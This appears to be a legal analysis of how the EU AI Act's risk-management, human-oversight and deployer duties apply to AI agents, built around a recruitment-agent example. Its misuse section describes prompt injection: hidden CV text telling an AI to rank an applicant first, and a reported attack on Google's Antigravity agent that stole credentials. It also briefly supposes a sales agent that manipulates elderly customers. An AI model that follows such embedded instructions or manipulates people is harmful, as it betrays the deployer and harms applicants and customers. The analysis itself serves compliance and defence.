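# How Articles 9, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply to AI agents

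## What are Articles 9, 14 and 26, and when do they apply?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It is meant to support a single European market for AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act also applies to some companies outside the EU. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the clause that sets this scope. The clause covers a Californian company that sells an AI system in France, and a company whose system runs outside the EU but produces output that people use in the EU.

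Articles 9, 14 and 26 concern high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for systems whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The company that supplies such a system must manage the system's risks under Article 9 and build it so that people can oversee it under Article 14. Article 26 sets duties for the organisation that uses the system. None of the three articles applies until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so no regulator has decided a case under them, and any account of how they apply to AI agents has to rely on the Act's wording and official guidance.

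### A law built like product-safety law

Under EU rules on toys, lifts and medical devices, the manufacturer checks the product against legal requirements before selling it and marks it with the letters CE to declare that it conforms. The manufacturer also answers to a national authority that can order the product off the market. The AI Act applies the same approach to software. The *Article 3* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act defines conformity assessment, CE marking, withdrawal, recall and market surveillance in terms similar to those in the other product rules. The Act also defines risk as engineers do, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

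A party's obligations under the Act depend on the risk of the use and the party's role. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits some practices, including certain kinds of harmful manipulation. It permits high-risk systems under strict requirements. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The rest are largely unregulated.

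Articles 9, 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can count as high-risk through EU product-safety law or through a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. The risk level depends on what people use the system for, so the same language model can power a recipe assistant with few obligations and a hiring tool with many.

The product-safety approach works best when the maker can describe in advance what the product will do, as with a lift. It works less well for software that chooses its own next step, and this causes much of the legal uncertainty about agents.

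### The parties and the terms

A **provider** is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A company that commissions a tool from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is the provider. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a firm that builds a tool for its own staff can be both the provider and the user.

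A **deployer** is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A travel agency that uses an agent to plan holidays for its customers is a deployer, but someone who uses one to plan a family holiday is not.

The **intended purpose** is the use the provider means the system to have, including the context and conditions of that use, as set out in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and the provider's promotional and sales material. A vendor therefore cannot advertise a function and then treat it as outside the intended purpose because the manual leaves it out. Use outside the intended purpose may still count as reasonably foreseeable misuse if it could result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably foresee. The **instructions for use** are the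 information the provider gives the deployer about what the system is for and how to use it properly.

A **general-purpose AI model** is a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The large language models behind today's chatbots are familiar examples. The Act regulates models and systems in different chapters. A company that builds a model into an AI system is a provider of that system, whether the model is its own or another company's. The Act calls such a company a "downstream provider".

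### Where AI agents fit

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools with little human involvement in between. For example, a program that drafts an email, finds the address, sends the message and acts on the reply is an agent, but one that only drafts the email and waits is not. This is a working definition, because the Act does not define the term.

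The European Commission gives its official view so far in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated entry in the questions and answers on its help site for the Act. It does not treat agents as a separate category. It says the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them, and that the rules for systems and models apply to agents as well. An agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose model, and it will usually count as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The Commission explains that it can hardly be more precise without a legal definition, since people use "AI agent" for different kinds of software. It sees broad agreement that, at a minimum, an agent takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. This is looser than the working definition above because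 it does not require several steps.

The text of the Act supports this reading. In the European Commission's copy, Article 3 defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, highlights autonomy and interaction among the seven elements of the definition set out in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The Act's definition is broad and very likely covers software that reads messages and acts on them.

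Whether the Act covers agents is an easier question than how its duties apply to them. The entry does not explain how a duty of risk management or human oversight applies to software that acts by itself, and the European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Its AI Office, which is responsible for much of the Act's supervision, is monitoring developments and has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. The entry also mentions rules outside the high-risk chapter. For example, a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards designating it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider.

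The amended Act mentions agents only in passing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and added a list of codes for the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. The codes describe which types of system each body is competent to assess. One covers emerging technologies that fit no other code, "including Agentic AI". This code creates no duty for providers or deployers of agents. It is also a little inconsistent with the rest of the list, because most agents would fit another code, for systems based on general-purpose models.

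### An example: the recruitment agent

Suppose a retailer that receives 2,000 job applications a month buys a recruitment agent from a software vendor. The agent reads the applications, ranks the candidates, books interviews through the store managers' calendars and emails rejections to the candidates it rules out. The vendor built the agent on another company's general-purpose model, which it pays to access.

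The company that develops the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. It has duties under the Act's chapter on such models, but Articles 9, 14 and 26 place none on it directly. However, Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the system's provider needs to comply.

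The vendor is the provider of the AI system because it decided what the agent is for, chose its tools and sells it under its own name. It must therefore comply with Articles 9 and 14, even though another company's model does the reading and ranking. The retailer is the deployer, so Article 26 applies to it. Its recruiters and store managers are not deployers themselves, because they work with the agent under the retailer's authority. The applicants have no compliance role, though the agent can affect their chances of being hired.

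### What the three articles require

**Article 9** requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set beforehand.

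**Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing it must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy, the last of which is important for agents.

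**Article 26** applies to the deployer, who must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties, including keeping the system's automatic logs for at least six months if the deployer controls them, and telling people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them.

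The three articles depend on one another, and the instructions for use connect them. Under Article 9, the provider must first reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider usually tells the deployer what it must do through the instructions for use, which Article 26 legally requires the deployer to follow.

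In the example, the vendor might build a screen where a recruiter can see and reverse each ranking, and write in the instructions that a recruiter should use it before rejections go out. Only the retailer can supply the recruiter, and under Article 26 it may organise its staff for this work as it chooses, provided they have the competence and authority to do it.

The deployer must also monitor the system and, where relevant, report to the provider, which must use what it learns from the system's use when evaluating risks. If the retailer's recruiters notice that the agent keeps ranking good candidates low, the retailer needs to tell the vendor. The arrangement depends on the vendor's instructions. If they are vague, the retailer has little to follow, although it must still appoint competent overseers.

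### When the articles apply

The Act takes effect in stages. The dates that matter most for agents, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of the rules in force |
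| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Articles 9, 14 and 26, for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

The 2027 and 2028 dates are new. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, links the proposal to delays in naming national authorities and in publishing technical standards and other compliance tools. The recitals of the amending regulation, which give the EU's reasons for it, similarly explain that companies would have had to comply before the standards and guidance were ready, and that keeping the old date did not justify the cost. Most of the standards are still unfinished.

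The amendment thus delayed the date for Annex III uses by sixteen months and the date for regulated products by twelve. It did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 26. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes AI used in employment among the delayed uses, so the recruitment agent's date is 2 December 2027. The article also warns organisations against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The prohibitions and the transparency duties already apply.

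Many web pages still give August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. For example, *Article 113*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, reproduces the superseded text, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates. The mistake is easy to make because 2 August 2026 remains the Act's general date of application. Readers who see that date next to Article 9, 14 or 26 can check it against the amended, consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

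Sources also give different dates for the EU's adoption of the Omnibus. The European Parliament briefing gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the EU's authoritative record of its laws, lists Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is also dated June. The Journal dates the regulation 8 July and its publication 24 July, which puts its entry into force on 27 July 2026.

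Some agents may stay outside the three articles for a time even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was already on the market before the relevant start date, the Act applies to its providers and deployers only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. If one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

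The vendor and the retailer could therefore both benefit if the vendor first sells its recruitment agent in the spring of 2027. It is unclear how long the benefit would last, because vendors often revise this kind of software, and neither Article 111 nor the recital that explains it settles whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one is a significant change in design.

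## Which AI agents do the three articles cover?

Articles 9, 14 and 26 apply to an AI agent only if it is a high-risk AI system under Article 6. That classification depends mainly on the use the provider intends, and the degree of autonomy is not a criterion. An agent that works unsupervised for a week can therefore fall outside all three articles, while a simple program that scores loan applicants is covered.

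The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, is the most detailed reading of Article 6 so far. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. But a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, describes them as a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, which national authorities should follow too.

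The European Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by late October 2026, when its help site still described them as a draft, so the wording may change. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

### The product route and the listed uses

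Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The system must be a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. Few office agents will meet these conditions. An agent that adjusts the dose on a hospital infusion pump probably would, since Annex I includes the law on medical devices, which requires outside assessment for many devices.

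Most high-risk agents will be classified as such under Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains a short list of specific uses, which the European Commission treats as exhaustive, so an agent working in one of these areas qualifies under this route only if its use is listed. In employment, for example, the annex covers recruiting people, deciding on their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. Software that assigns desks in a shared office is used at work but fits none of these uses.

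The European Commission must review the list every year and can add uses to it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if certain conditions hold.

A provider has to classify its system before release, when nobody has used it yet. The European Commission therefore takes "intended to be used", the phrase in most entries of Annex III, to mean the intended purpose as the provider defines it. Unless an exception applies, a system with a purpose listed in the annex is high-risk, even if that purpose is not its main one and no customer has used the system for it.

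### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

Some systems have a listed use but do little that could affect anyone. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt such a system if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the language of a finished promotion report.
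- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that bear on a claim for benefits.

The exceptions do not apply to the product route. The European Commission also reads them narrowly, because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights. It ties all four to the condition that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Converting CVs into a common format meets this condition, but marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the label is already a judgement about what the reader should consider. A system that recommends a result in a particular case cannot count as preparatory either.

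If a system has a use listed in Annex III and profiles people, none of the exceptions apply and it is always high-risk. The Act uses the definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without evaluating them.

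This rule applies only to systems with a use listed in Annex III, so an agent that profiles shoppers to recommend shoes does not become high-risk under it. The rule is hard to avoid for agents that do have a listed use. An agent that chooses its next action towards a person will often have to assess that person first, and software that does so from personal data is very likely profiling.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. In its draft, the European Commission expects them to record their reasons before release and to register the exempted system in an EU database, but the draft describes these duties as they stood before the Digital Omnibus became law. A market surveillance authority that disagrees with a provider's assessment can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them.

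### Human approval and linked agents

A vendor cannot keep an agent out of the high-risk category by having a person approve whatever it proposes, according to paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, and Article 14 requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk. Under paragraph 71, human involvement can still count as evidence that the system's own task is only procedural or preparatory.

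In the draft's examples, a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits can be exempt if the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Both examples involve a person, and the main difference is whether the software evaluates anyone. Still, the second example gives human review more weight than paragraph 70 suggests. It also relies on the summary being neutral, which is doubtful when the software determines what to leave out.

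AI agents often consist of several components, or of several agents that pass work to one another. Under paragraph 75, the European Commission treats the parts as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A provider therefore cannot divide a high-risk tool into modules and exempt each one. The paragraph expressly includes "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. Under paragraph 76, procedural functions can still be exempt if they are "genuinely separable" and do not contribute to outputs that materially influence the case.

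Paragraph 90 seems to go further, perhaps by accident. It rules out the exceptions for a component of a system that materially influences a decision, or for any component of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, a tool that only removes duplicate files would lose its exemption once it became part of an agent with a listed use, even if it affected no decision. The paragraph cites paragraph 72, which explains the meaning of "natural persons", but the Commission probably meant paragraph 75, which contains the condition about a high-risk purpose.

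Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, calls the single-system approach "a particularly helpful signal" given the spread of agentic AI. The software industry association BSA objects to these passages. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that a company with a low-risk tool could acquire high-risk duties because another company, which it does not control, built the tool into something else. Paragraph 75 gives this fear limited support, since it classifies the combined system, and whoever assembles that system would normally be its provider. Paragraph 90 gives it more support, because there the component itself "will still be classified as high-risk". The objection does not help the vendor in the recruitment example, because that vendor put all the parts together itself.

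### Agents with no particular purpose

Article 6 works best when a provider names a use, but many vendors offer agents that can do almost any task on a computer. The Act calls such a product a general-purpose AI system, meaning an AI system that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. Its provider may never mention recruitment or credit, yet a customer can type one instruction and have it rank job applicants.

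The European Commission addresses this problem in paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft. It starts from the Act's definition of intended purpose and asks providers to describe the envisaged use clearly, including the system's functions and the contexts it is for. Under paragraph 12, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

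A provider cannot rely on a disclaimer that its own marketing contradicts. Suppose the terms of service for an office assistant forbid its use in hiring, but a video on the provider's website shows a manager asking it for the five best applicants. Under the Commission's approach, the provider could not rely on those terms to exclude hiring. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation. The provider makes this assessment under the supervision of the national authorities.

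The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as creating a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk, and warns that this may set a demanding standard. It notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they want to sell a high-risk system. A company with a large sales department and many resellers may find it harder to keep every document consistent than to write the exclusion.

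### Is a foreseeable use an intended use?

The draft's reasoning about foreseeable use has a weak point. Paragraph 10 distinguishes the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is by definition a use outside that purpose. Paragraph 12 then uses foreseeability to help decide what the provider intended. If a customer ranks applicants with a general assistant, and the provider could have predicted this, the ranking might be misuse under paragraph 10 and part of the intended purpose under paragraph 12, but it cannot be both. Which one it is matters a great deal because the duty in Article 9 to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to systems that are already high-risk.

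One way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to use foreseeability only to interpret what the provider has said. If a provider offers an assistant "for every task in your business", a business would probably expect this to include ranking job applicants, but probably not controlling a water-treatment plant. Once the provider has consistently excluded a use, however, foreseeability would no longer matter for classification, even if some customers were bound to ignore the exclusion. This fits Wilson Sonsini's view that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose.

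Paragraph 12 is worded more loosely than this. Under it, the purpose is deemed to include high-risk uses whenever the materials are broad and lack exclusions, and foreseeable uses are only a case where this holds "in particular". A broadly marketed agent could therefore be high-risk because of uses its provider had no reason to expect.

BSA wants the reference to foreseeable uses removed. It argues that paragraph 12 replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability, since a general-purpose system can serve many uses and no provider can technically block all the high-risk ones. This argument only partly applies, because under the draft, providers should exclude those uses in their documents and marketing, and paragraphs 10 to 14 don't require providers to make them technically impossible.

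BSA's argument from Article 25 is harder to answer. Under that article, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and this expressly applies to general-purpose AI systems. Legislators therefore expected at least some of these systems to become high-risk only through another party's decision. If a general-purpose system were high-risk from the start whenever its provider said nothing about high-risk uses, this rule would matter only for general-purpose systems whose providers had excluded the use.

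There is a good case for considering how people use an agent. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the vendor sold the software for hiring or for general office work. A provider that hosts an agent on its own servers may be able to see how customers use it, and is usually better placed than a small employer to test for bias. If only the provider's formal statements counted, a provider could avoid Articles 9 and 14 for a widely used hiring tool by wording those statements carefully.

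The case for keeping to the provider's statements begins with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which covers the use intended by the provider "as specified" in its materials. It is hard to say that a provider specified a use that none of its documents mention. The provider must also classify the system before there is any actual use to consider. Compliance depends on context too, since testing an agent for recruitment takes different data and thresholds from testing it for credit or asylum claims. A provider that had to prepare for every use in Annex III might do none of it well. More likely, it would exclude them all in standard wording and give its customers no help with any of them.

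At the time of release, the provider's statements seem a better test than actual use, provided that marketing counts as much as the manual. Actual use can become relevant later. If a vendor learns that many customers screen applicants with its general assistant and then publishes a template for the task, its materials show a high-risk purpose. If it learns the same thing and does nothing, the answer is less clear, because paragraph 12 is about how a provider describes its system, not what it knows about its customers' behaviour.

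### Four agents classified

The recruitment agent from the example is high-risk. Annex III lists analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and the European Commission gives a ranking tool for recruiters as an example. The agent also uses applicants' personal data to judge their suitability, which is profiling, so no exception is available. Its interview scheduling is not exempt because the bookings follow from the ranking. Scheduling would be exempt if the vendor sold it as a separate product that booked meetings with people a recruiter had chosen. The agent's rejection emails also follow from the ranking, unlike the automatic acknowledgements that the draft exempts, which have no effect on anyone's chances.

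A shop's customer-service agent that tracks parcels, answers questions and issues refunds is not high-risk, because Annex III lists no such use. If the agent also decided which customers may take out a loan, it would probably be evaluating their creditworthiness, which is a listed use. The European Commission excludes systems that only help people complete a credit application and systems that handle complaints after a loan decision. It considers a chatbot that assists officials with healthcare or care benefits high-risk if it gives legal answers tailored to an applicant's case, but exempts one that looks up the applicant's age. An agent that scores the human staff who take over its calls would fall under Annex III's employment uses.

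Annex III does not list software development, so a coding agent that edits files, runs tests and fixes faults is normally not high-risk. If a developer uses it to build a recruitment tool, that tool is high-risk, but the agent's classification does not change. Many coding agents can run any command on a computer and could sort job applications if told to, but that is not their intended purpose as long as the provider presents them as coding tools. Classification needs more care if the provider intends the agent to act as a safety component in running a power grid or other critical infrastructure. A feature that reports each developer's output to a manager could also make the agent high-risk, because it monitors performance at work. The European Commission exempts software that supports workers and flags problems only to them.

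A general office assistant that reads email, searches files, fills in forms and drafts reports is the hardest to classify. Under the draft, it is high-risk if the vendor offers it for any kind of work and does not exclude the uses in Annex III. It is probably not high-risk if all the vendor's materials clearly exclude those uses, which include screening applicants, appraising staff and assessing credit. A single template called "shortlist candidates" could invalidate the exclusion. A customer who used the assistant for an excluded purpose might become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

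A vendor that accepts high-risk status for its assistant may not have to apply the rules to everything the assistant does. In its passage on credit scores, the European Commission states that compliance should be assessed only for the system's high-risk purpose. If the same principle applies to other uses, the vendor would have to manage the risks of staff appraisal under Article 9, but not those of booking flights. That would remove part of the burden that BSA fears, though a vendor whose assistant was open to every listed use would still have a lot to test.

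### Rules for agents that are not high-risk

Agents outside the high-risk category still have to comply with other parts of the Act. The European Commission considers two of the prohibitions in Article 5 particularly relevant to them, those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Compliance may require designing the agent with safeguards against prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. For example, a sales agent that learned to pressure confused elderly customers into expensive contracts would be a concern even if nobody had instructed it to.

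The transparency duties in Article 50 cover agents that interact with people or generate content. People need not be told that an agent is a machine where this is obvious, but telling them is particularly useful when the agent contacts someone who never chose to use it, such as a customer who receives a call about an unpaid bill. A code of practice explains how to comply, and *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines for providers and deployers on 20 July 2026. These duties are much lighter than those in Articles 9 and 14, since Article 50 does not require anyone to test the agent for errors or to be able to stop it.

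Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, must also assess and reduce risks that could spread widely through society. According to the European Commission, this includes considering a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to show compliance, sets out the details in its safety and security chapter.

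The Code treats a model's ability to operate autonomously, its access to tools and the level of human oversight as factors that can contribute to systemic risk. Signatories must also assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code's suggested safeguards include ways to make groups of interacting agents safer, such as identifying the agents and monitoring incidents. These commitments concern large-scale harm and apply to the model's provider, not to a company that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model. The Code does not require anyone to check whether such an agent refuses refunds unfairly.

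## What misuse of an agent must its provider foresee?

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk agent to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The provider need not imagine every possible abuse, but it cannot assume that customers will follow the manual. Foreseeable misuse is harder to determine for an agent than for most products, because strangers can influence an agent through the text it reads and the agent chooses some of its own steps.

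### The definition in Article 3(13)

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Those other systems can themselves be AI systems.

Misuse in this sense does not require bad intent. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions, so a recruiter who skips a required check to save time is misusing the agent. The definition also leaves open whose behaviour counts, so it could cover a job applicant or a thief as well as the deployer's staff.

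Because "reasonably foreseeable" stands directly before "human behaviour", a reader could conclude that interaction with other systems counts even when nobody could have foreseen it. That reading is probably wrong, since the term being defined is "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

Recital 65, which explains Article 9, is a little narrower. Under it, providers should cover uses that can reasonably be expected from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system's characteristics and use. The phrase comes from the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, where a typical case would be a worker who removes a guard to clear a jam faster. This background suggests that lawmakers were thinking of carelessness and shortcuts more than elaborate schemes. But Article 3(13) is worded more broadly, and only the article is binding. The AI Act also added a reference to other systems that the Machinery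 Directive's definition lacks, which helps in applying the Act to agents that exchange data with other software.

### Where misuse enters the risk assessment

Article 9(2) divides risk management into steps. Point (a) requires the provider to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when used for its intended purpose. Point (b) requires it to estimate and evaluate the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Point (c) requires it to evaluate other risks that come to light in the data it must collect about the system after release, through post-market monitoring.

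Point (a) does not mention misuse, so on a strict reading the provider must evaluate risks that it never had to identify. Point (d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), so a vendor could argue that it need only estimate the risk of managers misusing its agent and write the estimate down.

The argument would probably fail. A provider cannot evaluate a risk without identifying it first, and Article 9(5) refers to reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2. Under Recital 65, providers should identify and mitigate risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions. Articles 13 and 14 also support this reading. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks, and Article 14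 requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise those risks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the assessment of foreseeable misuse, citing point (b), alongside the duty to define the intended purpose.

The wording still affects what a provider must assess. For intended use, the risk must be known or reasonably foreseeable, whereas for misuse the conduct must be foreseeable, and the provider must then evaluate the risks that "may emerge" from it. If a provider can predict that managers will try its agent on existing staff, it cannot ignore a resulting harm just because the harm is unusual.

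Article 9(2)(c) contains no foreseeability test. When a provider's monitoring reveals a harmful use that nobody predicted, the provider has to evaluate that risk from then on. Whether a misuse was foreseeable therefore matters most before release.

Article 9(3) further limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says this arguably excludes harm from emergent behaviour and real-world interactions that providers do not anticipate. That may overstate the limit's effect, because a provider can often reduce the harm an agent does without knowing what events would lead to it, for example by removing one of the agent's tools.

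### Misuse by the retailer's own staff

Suppose a store manager who has to cut jobs uploads staff files to the recruitment agent and asks it to rank the team from strongest to weakest. The vendor sold the agent for recruitment, not for choosing whom to dismiss. This is a clear case of reasonably foreseeable misuse, because the agent already does something very similar with applicants and, if managers can log in and upload documents, the misuse takes no skill.

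Tests on job applications would not show how the agent would treat a worker who has just returned from parental leave. That is a reason to take the misuse seriously, even if the vendor never claimed that the agent could judge employees. The product's design would be a better defence than such tests. If the agent accepts documents only through the retailer's careers page, a manager would have to submit colleagues' files as fake applications, which is much less predictable. If the vendor's advertising suggested ranking "any team", the use would fall within the intended purpose and would not be misuse.

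Recruiters who approve the agent's rejections without reading the applications may or may not be misusing it, depending on the instructions for use. If the instructions require a recruiter to read each application before confirming a rejection, approval without reading breaches a condition of use and is misuse. If they require only that a recruiter "review the ranking", someone who glances at the list and clicks has arguably complied. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, is then an ordinary risk of intended use.

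*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) searches Articles 9 to 15 for the sources of risk they imply. It connects Article 14 with automation bias, and Article 13 with system limitations that could contribute to "misuse or over-reliance". Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risk of over-reliance whether or not it is classed as misuse.

Whether misuse was foreseeable could affect who is blamed for a failure. A vendor might write instructions that require recruiters to read every application carefully, then describe every failure as the customer's misuse. Suppose that the agent proposes 1,900 rejections a month and that a proper review takes five minutes (both figures are assumptions). The reviews would take about 158 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. A recruiter with one hour each working day would have about 40 seconds per applicant. A vendor that knows its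 customer's volumes can work this out before the sale, so it can foresee that the customer is unlikely to follow the instructions.

### Hidden instructions in a CV

A job applicant adds a line to a CV, in white letters on a white background, that instructs any AI system reading it to rank the applicant first. A recruiter cannot see the line, but an agent processes it with the rest of the text and may follow it. This is an example of prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent will follow them.

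Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The hidden line seems to meet each part of this test. The retailer invited the applicant to send a CV but did not authorise them to direct the agent.

The doubt comes from the second half of the paragraph, which lists kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, criticise the list for reflecting familiar threats rather than agent-specific ones such as prompt injection. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats prompt injection as the kind of manipulation that Article 15 addresses.

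The second view is the more convincing reading of the law, because the general rule comes first and the list only names measures that the provider must include where appropriate. Hidden text is arguably also an input designed to make the model err, although one could object that a language model is working normally when it follows written instructions. The criticism is stronger as a complaint about guidance, since a vendor can learn little from the list about what to test when an attack takes several steps.

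Whether the hidden line is also foreseeable misuse depends on who is using the agent. The retailer is using it exactly as intended, and the applicant is not using it in any normal sense. But Article 3(13) refers to human behaviour without specifying whose, and a successful injection makes the agent serve someone else's purpose.

The vendor's duty under Article 9 does not depend on the answer. The agent is intended to read documents from strangers who have a stake in the result, so manipulated documents are a foreseeable risk under point (a). Article 15(5) concerns the system's resistance to the attack, while Article 9 requires the vendor to consider the people the attack could harm. An honest applicant might lose an interview, and the harm could be greater if hidden text made the agent email other candidates' details to an outsider. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which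 hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code.

Some ordinary conduct falls near the boundary of Article 15(5). An applicant who invents a degree in visible text is lying, but the lie could deceive a human reader too and exploits no weakness in the system. Putting the same false degree in invisible text is closer to an attack, because it targets only the software. A recruiter who adds hidden instructions to a friend's CV is probably not a third party, so Article 15(5) may not apply, but the conduct would be misuse under Article 3(13).

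### False data from another company's agent

Suppose the retailer also uses a background-check company whose agent messages the recruitment agent about each applicant's qualifications. The company's agent wrongly reports that a group of applicants lack a certificate the job requires, and the recruitment agent rejects them.

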